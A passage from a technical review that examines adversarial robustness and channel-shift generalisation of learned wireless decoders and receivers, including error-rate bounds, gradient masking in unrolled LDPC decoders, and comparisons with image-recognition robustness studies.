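A mathematical bound leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a decoder errs with probability $P$ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the perturbation have length $\|\delta\|_2$. Define

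$$B=Q\!\left(Q^{-1}(P)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the Gaussian tail probability from the theory section. No perturbation chosen without knowledge of the noise can raise the error rate above $B$, because no test separates shifted from unshifted noise better than the matched filter. An attacker who sees the noise and finds the best perturbation can always raise it to at least $B$, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The table gives $1/B$ for CrossMPT on LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB.

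| Perturbation size | Share of received energy | Length divided by $\sigma$ | $1/B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the formula | 0.0001% | 0.015 | 47,000 |
| Limit in the text | 0.1% | 0.49 | 6,700 |
| Size implied by the random test | 2.3% | 2.4 | 25 |

At either stated limit, a universal perturbation could not have lowered the figure to 640. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, even though the unperturbed result is based on only about 20 errors in a million codewords. Either the perturbations were larger than stated, or the perturbed and unperturbed results are not comparable. No single larger size would explain all the results, because at 4 dB the random perturbation degraded CrossMPT's performance by only about 0.05 dB.

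The meaning of the PGD result depends on the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation had a thousandth of the energy, CrossMPT's score of 26 would be far below the 6,700 that an ideally shaped decision boundary would allow, and CrossMPT would be fragile. If the perturbation had 2.3% of the energy, no decoder with the same unperturbed error rate could score much above 25 against the best attack, so a score of 26 would not indicate a special weakness.

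The comparison with belief propagation has a similar problem. On LDPC(121,60), if extra noise explained CrossMPT's loss under the random perturbation, the same noise would lower sum-product to about 3,200, not 14,000. The learned decoders may therefore have faced larger perturbations than the classical ones. The difference in transfer is large enough to be suggestive, but confirming it would require repeating the experiment and recording the actual length of each perturbation.

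### Belief propagation has its own worst-case noise

Lei and colleagues never computed a perturbation against a classical decoder, so their results don't show that belief propagation resists attacks designed for it. Coding theorists had already studied that question, because the rare noise patterns that defeat iterative decoders determine how often these decoders fail at high SNR.

Stepanov (2011), in *Instantons causing iterative decoding to cycle*, searched for the smallest noise that makes min-sum decoding fail on a 155-bit code. Any two of the code's codewords differ in at least 20 bits, so the optimal decoder withstands any noise whose squared length is below 20. Min-sum failed on noise with a squared length of 11.48, 57% of that limit. Its output repeated every 12 iterations without reaching any codeword.

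Stepanov gives a small example with four bits and two codewords, all +1 and all −1. The transmitter sends all +1, and the receiver gets values proportional to −3, 1, 3 and 3. Their sum is positive, so the optimal decoder correctly chooses all +1. The min-sum decoder moves the error from bit to bit forever, because five overlapping checks on four bits create loops. Min-sum isn't trained on data, so this failure comes entirely from the approximation in the algorithm.

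Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, found the same kind of vulnerability in other algorithms that involve no learning. These algorithms estimate an unknown signal by repeatedly reducing an error measure, and a small change to the input can move the minimum they seek. In least squares, for example, if one component of the signal reaches the receiver at a tenth of its strength, the estimate multiplies any perturbation of the received component by ten. A classical algorithm can therefore be sensitive to small perturbations even when its model of the channel is correct.

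### Neural receivers under attack

Many wireless systems use OFDM, which divides a band into narrow subcarriers and sends symbols on all of them in parallel. Some of these symbols are pilots, which the receiver already knows. A classical receiver uses the pilots to estimate the channel, corrects the other symbols for the channel's effects and computes log-odds for each bit. A neural receiver does all this with one network and usually passes the log-odds to an ordinary LDPC decoder.

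Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, tested whether an unrolled LDPC decoder protects the neural receiver that feeds it. They attacked two neural receivers, each followed by ten iterations of belief propagation, in a simulated 5G uplink. The decoder at first seemed to help, because standard attacks on the final output did hardly more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power.

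The apparent protection came from gradient masking. Harmful perturbations existed, but the attack failed to find them because the gradient it used was almost zero. The hyperbolic tangent in the belief-propagation formula is nearly flat when the log-odds are large. In one receiver, the gradient with respect to the input shrank from about $10^{-3}$ after the first iteration to $10^{-7}$ after the fifth.

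Saini and colleagues recovered a usable gradient in two ways. One attack used the decoder's output after every iteration, and the other bypassed the decoder and was designed to corrupt the log-odds it receives. When perturbations were computed on one set of channels and applied to others, the second attack made half the blocks fail at an SPR of 10 dB. Reaching the same failure rate took a stronger perturbation with the first attack, at 5 dB, and a still stronger one with Gaussian noise, at 1.5 dB. When the attacker knew the exact channel, nearly every block failed at every strength tested, down to a perturbation with about a fifth of the noise power.

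Adding the classical decoder therefore hid the weakness without removing it. Saini and colleagues did not attack a classical receiver, so their experiment does not show how much worse a neural receiver is. The perturbations that transferred best were concentrated on the pilots, which a classical receiver also depends on, so they would probably degrade its performance too.

Other work looks inside neural receivers for quantities that classical receivers use. Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios*, trained a second network to predict the SNR from the activations of DeepRx, one of the receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked. Predictions from the middle layers were the most accurate. DeepRx therefore retains information about noise, which a good classical receiver also needs, but the result does not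 show that it uses this information in the same way.

### Neural receivers on changed channels

Neural receivers show the same mixed record on new channels as modulation classifiers. Obeed and Jian (2025), in *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, compared a neural receiver with a classical linear one on 18 simulated channel models. The neural receiver did better on channels similar to those it was trained on. But it did worse than the linear receiver when it was trained on a channel with a delay spread (the spread in echo arrival times) of 100 nanoseconds and tested on a different model with 1,000 nanoseconds. On one of the 18 channels, it did better than the linear receiver at low SNR but worse at high SNR.

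Training on more channels did not remove the problem. Obeed and Jian trained one version on three channel models and another on seven, and both failed on the same unfamiliar channel. The two versions used different modulations, so the comparison isn't exact, but they report similar trends with the modulations swapped. To address the failure, they added a small third network that selects which receiver to use based on the received pilots. On randomly chosen channels, the combination did at least as well as the better of the two receivers.

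In *Learning During Detection*, Obeed and Jian (2026) trained a receiver at delay spreads of 40 to 50 nanoseconds, where it clearly beat the linear receiver and came close to one with perfect knowledge of the channel. At 400 to 410 nanoseconds, its error rate rose sharply, especially at high SNR. Further training on 50,000 samples from the new channel, compared with 20 million in the initial training, brought it close to its original performance. Much of what the network had learned was probably still useful, as in Perenda and colleagues' experiment with a retrained last layer.

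Other learned systems kept their advantage after a change of channel:

- *Low-overhead superimposed training:* the receiver in *Low-Overhead Receiver Design for Data-Dependent Superimposed Training via Deep Learning* (2026) still beat both reference receivers after a move from fast motion and a delay spread of 363 nanoseconds to milder conditions.
- *Learned modulation:* the jointly trained transmitter and receiver in *Deep-OFDM* (2025) kept their lead over conventional QAM with a neural receiver on an unfamiliar channel model.
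- *Detection with several antennas:* in *Model-Driven Deep Learning for MIMO Detection* (2019), a classical detector with a few learned parameters still beat the original algorithm when the correlation between antennas changed.
- *Decoding:* *Interpreting Neural Min-Sum Decoders* (2022) reports that min-sum with learned weights, trained on AWGN, still beat plain min-sum on a fading channel. With 5% more training, on the new channel, it matched a decoder trained entirely there.

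Whether a learned system outperforms a classical algorithm on a new channel seems to depend partly on how the classical algorithm handles the change. The linear receiver in Obeed and Jian's tests measures each new channel from its pilots, so its assumptions stay roughly right when the channel model changes. Other classical algorithms keep assumptions that the new channel violates. In *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018), a neural decoder trained on AWGN handled some non-Gaussian noise better than the standard turbo decoder, which is designed for Gaussian noise. In *LEARN Codes* (2018), a learned code trained on AWGN outperformed a convolutional code with its usual decoder on two non-Gaussian channels.

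A neural receiver can also depend on the particular pilot sequence used in training. *Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers* (2026) describes a receiver trained with one fixed pilot sequence on signals distorted by a power amplifier. It made 29% fewer bit errors than a linear receiver when tested with that sequence, but more when tested with others. Longer training reduced this dependence, and after 36,000 steps the receiver made 39.1% fewer errors than the linear one on unfamiliar pilots at 30 dB SNR. Training with random pilots raised the reduction to 48.7%. Here too, more varied training helped without adversarial perturbations.

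### Adversarial training of receivers and decoders

Lei and colleagues, Saini and colleagues, and Obeed and Jian all used ordinary training, so their results show how learned systems can fail but not whether adversarial training would prevent those failures. A limited search found no tests of an adversarially trained decoder or detector on a mismatched channel.

The closest work is by Sofer and colleagues, who study deep unfolding. This technique fixes the number of iterations in a classical algorithm and treats each iteration as a layer of a network, with its step size and other settings as trainable weights. They prove a limit on how far a perturbation can move the network's output. The limit depends on the learned settings, so training can make the algorithm more or less sensitive to perturbations. In their experiments, which include aiming signals from an antenna array, adversarial training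 reduced this sensitivity. This is evidence that adversarial training can make an algorithm more robust while preserving its classical structure, but not that the algorithm would do better on a new channel.

Some receiver designs guard against uncertainty about the channel. *Distributionally Robust Receive Combining* (2024) chooses the receiver with the lowest error under the worst signal distribution near the one estimated from the pilots. According to the review *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), one version of this minimax problem reduces to diagonal loading, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the estimated covariance matrix. The robust filter for coloured noise in the theory section has the same form. This protects against errors in estimating the current channel, but the receiver still has to measure each new one. *Robust MIMO Detection With Imperfect CSI* (2023) also designs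 a neural detector for estimation errors, but treats them as random instead of worst-case.

Anyone who adversarially trains a receiver would also have to avoid the gradient masking that Saini and colleagues found. Perturbations computed through the whole LDPC decoder would be hardly more harmful than Gaussian noise, so training on them would amount to adding noise. The resulting receiver would look robust in any test that used the same weak attack.

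## What image recognition shows about robust features and changed data

Maroto and colleagues took the idea of robust features from image recognition, where researchers have tested both claims on far more networks. Nobody can compute the optimal classifier for photographs, so researchers there define alignment more loosely, asking whether a network's features resemble what people see or help with other tasks. "Transfer" can mean retraining some or all of a network on labelled images from a new task, or using it unchanged on images unlike its training data. Only the second meaning matches the claim about new radio channels.

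### Training sets with only one kind of feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* whether non-robust features are real patterns or accidents of training. They altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that only certain features could predict the label.

To build a robust training set, they first trained a network adversarially. For each training image $x$, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer, $g$, responded to it almost as it did to $x$:

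$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

They gave the adjusted image $x_r$ the label of $x$. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so mainly the features the robust network used could predict it. They built a non-robust set in the same way from an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each set without any attacks. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, where $\varepsilon$ is the maximum $\ell_2$ length of the attack.

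| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The network trained on the robust set resisted attacks far better than the ordinary network, even though its training included no attacked images. Robustness therefore depends partly on which features the data contain.

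In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all these labels are wrong. Networks trained on these images and labels still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the chosen class was random, and 43.7% when it was always the next class in the list. Guessing would give 10%. With the next-class labels, robust features consistently point to the wrong answer, so the correct answers must have come from non-robust features.

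This result counts against Maroto and colleagues' view that perturbations expose spurious correlations in the training data, because accidental patterns would not have predicted the labels of new test images. To run the same experiment in radio, one could perturb QPSK signals towards BPSK and vice versa, swap their labels, train a new network on them and test it on unperturbed signals. If the network did well, the perturbations would contain genuine signal statistics, and the likelihood formula could help show whether the optimal classifier uses them too.

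Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that non-robust features might be useful only to the training method that produced them. They built similar robust and non-robust sets and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning, filling in hidden parts of images, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on the features from each method and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

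Their test is stricter than alignment with an optimal detector requires, so a feature can fail it and still be right for classification. For example, the likelihoods of the candidate modulations contain everything needed to choose the modulation, but they would be of little use for filling in missing samples.

Li and colleagues also found that robust training sets give networks less robustness than they seemed to. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 of the pixel range, a network trained with labels on one robust set was 3.5% accurate, and one trained contrastively was 0.2% accurate. They conclude that good features in the data aren't enough and that the network's training must also address robustness. The cause of adversarial examples remains disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network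 represents more features than it has neurons.

### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

The gradients of robust image networks often look meaningful to people. Similarly, the adversarially trained network's perturbations in SafeAMC looked closer to the constellation. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the edges in the image was about +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for ordinary ones, although both kinds of gradient highlighted the same object.

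A classifier's gradient can be meaningful and still differ from the optimal classifier's gradient. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with opposite means and correlated noise. They proved that robust training under an $\ell_2$ attack makes the learned noise covariance more like that of white noise, and that the gradient can then align better with the line between the class means. But this takes the classifier further from the most accurate rule, as with the robust filter for coloured noise in the theory section.

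In the two-sample example, the optimal filter is 79 degrees from the line between the class means, and the robust filter is 52 degrees from it. The robust filter's gradient therefore looks more like the difference between the classes, but it is 26 degrees from the optimal gradient. In white noise, the optimal gradient already points along that line, so this conflict does not arise for two known signals on an AWGN channel.

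In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that perturbations computed against an ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, while those computed against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, like natural images. They suggest that this may be another reason robust gradients look meaningful. In a modulation classifier, the same concentration at low frequencies would produce larger symbol shifts in a constellation plot, but as noted earlier, such shifts need not reflect any knowledge of the constellation.

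Theory supports this caution. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Srinivas and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients stay within the directions in which the data carry relevant signal if and only if the classifier resists perturbations outside those directions. For an AWGN channel with a known pulse shape, the relevant directions are those the receiver filter passes, so the result concerns $\rho$, the share of gradient energy that passes the filter in the alignment score proposed earlier. It does not cover $c$, which measures whether a trained network's gradient points the right way within the constellation plane.

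A network may also follow the structure of its data less closely than its meaningful-looking gradients suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the directions in which natural images vary most with the main directions of a network's perceptual manifold, roughly the set of inputs it assigns to a class. The overlap was consistent with chance for ordinary networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

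Networks can have meaningful gradients without adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* trained networks to match the direction of their gradients to image edges, without directly limiting the gradients' size, which made the networks more robust. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports meaningful gradients in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than their input does. This design makes them robust without adversarial training. Both results add to the case for the smooth-gradient controls proposed earlier, though neither shows that meaningful gradients arise without robustness.

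Gradients can also be misleading. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every class score changes each score's gradient but not the class probabilities. This does not affect the constellation plots, because FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities. It does not affect the proposed alignment score either, because the added function cancels in the log-odds.

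### What the last layer retains

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied a network's representation of an image, meaning the values in its last hidden layer. With an ordinary network, they could change an image almost invisibly and make its representation nearly match that of a very different image. With an adversarially trained network, representations matched closely only if the images also looked similar. They could also start from random noise and recover a recognisable version of an image from the adversarially trained network's representation of it.

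This also worked for images from classes that were not in the training data and for structured random patterns. Adversarial training therefore affected the network's features well beyond the small perturbations used in training, which makes the transfer claim more plausible. But Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the representation kept the content of unfamiliar images, not whether a classifier labelled them correctly.

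Being able to reconstruct a signal from a radio classifier's representation would not show that the classifier uses the optimal detector's features. Such a representation must preserve much of the symbol sequence, but the optimal modulation classifier needs only one likelihood per modulation and can discard which symbols the transmitter sent.

### Fine-tuning on a new task

The most favourable image results come from networks that receive further training. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then adapted the networks to 12 other image datasets, either by training only a new last layer or by fine-tuning the whole network. The table shows results for five of the datasets and an average over all 12.

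| New dataset | Last layer: ordinary | Last layer: robust | Whole network: ordinary | Whole network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| SUN397 | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

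With a new last layer, the average gain was 5.1 percentage points, but more than half of the total came from the two CIFAR datasets. The other ten gained 2.7 points on average. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the average gain to 0.8 points.

Robust networks did better on new tasks even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues explain this by arguing that accuracy and robustness each affect performance on the new task separately. Among networks trained at the same attack strength, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. A loss of accuracy on the original data therefore does not rule out better features for a new task, which is a point in favour of Maroto and colleagues.

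The best attack strength depended on the new dataset, and was $\varepsilon=3$ for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that strong attacks remove the fine details needed to separate similar classes. CIFAR images contain few such details because they are tiny and must be enlarged for the network. When the researchers first shrank the images in all the datasets to the same small size, the effect of attack strength became much more uniform across datasets.

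These attacks were weaker than those in SafeAMC. If the images have 224 by 224 pixels and their values typically differ from the mean by a quarter of the pixel range, $\varepsilon=3$ corresponds to an SPR of about 30 dB. For most datasets, the best strengths correspond to 50 dB or more. Dense constellations also depend on fine detail, so the 20 dB attacks used in training may have been too strong for a fair test of the transfer claim.

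The equivalent test in radio would be to keep a network's features fixed and train a new last layer on labelled signals from the new channel. Perenda and colleagues did this with an ordinary network and recovered about 20 points on AWGN. Repeating the test with an adversarially trained network would show whether its features are better, but not whether the network works on a new channel without further training.

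### Unchanged use on new images

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested unchanged use on a much larger scale, with 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. To allow for differences in starting accuracy, they used the kind of plot proposed earlier for radio and fitted a curve $\beta$ to the ordinary networks. A network $f$ with accuracies $\mathrm{acc}_1$ on the original images and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ on the new ones has an effective robustness of

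$$\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A positive value means the network does better on the new images than an ordinary network with the same original accuracy would. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes the same network's $\mathrm{acc}_2$. A useful method should improve both measures.

On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, resistance to attacks did not predict effective robustness (the correlation was −0.05). Adversarially trained networks did better on neighbouring video frames, where the differences between images are small. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another, meaning that they lost less accuracy than expected. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training still gave higher accuracy on the changed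 frames.

Stronger support for the transfer claim comes from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. On this dataset, an adversarially trained network with built-in feature denoising had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so a robust network can do better on substantially different images. However, across the natural shifts Taori and colleagues studied, only training on larger and more varied datasets helped broadly, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

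A limited search found no later study of comparable breadth. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports this improvement on a task closer to radio than image recognition is. Sound recordings, like radio signals, vary with the equipment and surroundings, so the negative image results may not apply to every kind of signal.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

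Yin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, training with added Gaussian noise, and training with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations from which they removed brightness and contrast changes. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

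| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 9.0 points, which is evidence that it helps on changed data. But training with Gaussian noise helped slightly more on corrupted images and reduced clean accuracy much less, and AutoAugment helped more than either without reducing clean accuracy. These image results strengthen the case for including noise-trained and augmented networks in any radio experiment.

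Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Natural images are concentrated at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high ones and become less sensitive to noise and many kinds of blur. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies, which the network now relies on more. The same mechanism would make a modulation classifier less sensitive to noise outside the signal's band, but it would not help with a phase rotation, which leaves the signal in the same band.

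Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's preference for certain frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the network's design. They changed this preference directly by penalizing the gradient's frequency content, which improved accuracy in robustness tests. A similar penalty would be a useful control in radio, because it could make a network ignore what the receiver filter removes without training it on attacks.

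More recent forms of adversarial training have changed these results only moderately. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, *Generalist++* (2025) reports accuracies of about 75% for standard adversarial training with both networks tested, and 77.4% for the best alternative. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the larger network scored 42.1% with standard adversarial training and 47.7% with the best alternative. These comparisons include no ordinarily trained network, so they do not measure the benefit of robustness itself.

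### Robust networks and spurious cues

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on cues that fail on new data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, first studied a linear model with two groups of features. The core features determine the output. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information once those are known. A model trained without adversarial training ignores the spurious features if it has enough data.

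This changes when there is an attacker. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits, the attacker has a limited total budget and can use all of it on the core features if the model uses only those. Giving spurious features some weight too makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to divide the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit that SafeAMC uses, changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, so the model uses spurious features only when they are larger than the core ones and therefore harder to disrupt.

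Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained under an $\ell_2$ limit and ten under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For one ResNet-50 trained with a strong $\ell_2$ attack, it fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

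The type of shift also mattered. On artificially corrupted ImageNet images, where the backgrounds still matched the objects, robust and ordinary networks kept about the same share of their original accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects rotated, from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, robust networks kept a smaller share than ordinary ones. Because ObjectNet changes all three, this result alone does not prove that the backgrounds were responsible, but the tests with exchanged backgrounds support that explanation.

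Radio data can contain cues that are both hard to perturb and specific to a channel. One is the small quadrature component of BPSK signals on a channel without rotation, discussed earlier. Half of a QPSK signal's power is in quadrature, so an attacker would have to add half the signal's power, an SPR of 3 dB, to give a BPSK signal the same quadrature power. Adversarial training at 20 dB therefore does not push a network to stop using this cue. The cue also differs from an image background in that the optimal detector for the training channel uses it.

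### From fog to fading

Among image corruptions, fog resembles fading more than noise does, because it transforms the image instead of adding an independent disturbance. Yin and colleagues tried to prepare a network for fog by training it on random noise with fog's average frequency content. Accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The network had become more resistant to low-frequency noise, but this didn't help with fog. Fading and echoes also transform the signal, so training on additive perturbations of the same size or spectrum could fail for the same reason.

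Training on the transformation itself has worked better for images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks trained against learned models of natural changes such as snow. The method searches for harmful settings of the change instead of altering pixels independently. These networks outperformed the alternatives on street signs in more severe conditions than those used in training. Liu and Yang's training on difficult wireless channels follows a similar principle. Radio researchers don't need to learn the transformation from examples because the formulas for rotation, fading and echoes are already known.

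Radio researchers can also use the likelihood classifier to measure how much accuracy any classifier must lose on a new channel. For images, Taori and colleagues had to rely on people who had checked the labels to argue that a good classifier should do equally well on the original and new test sets.
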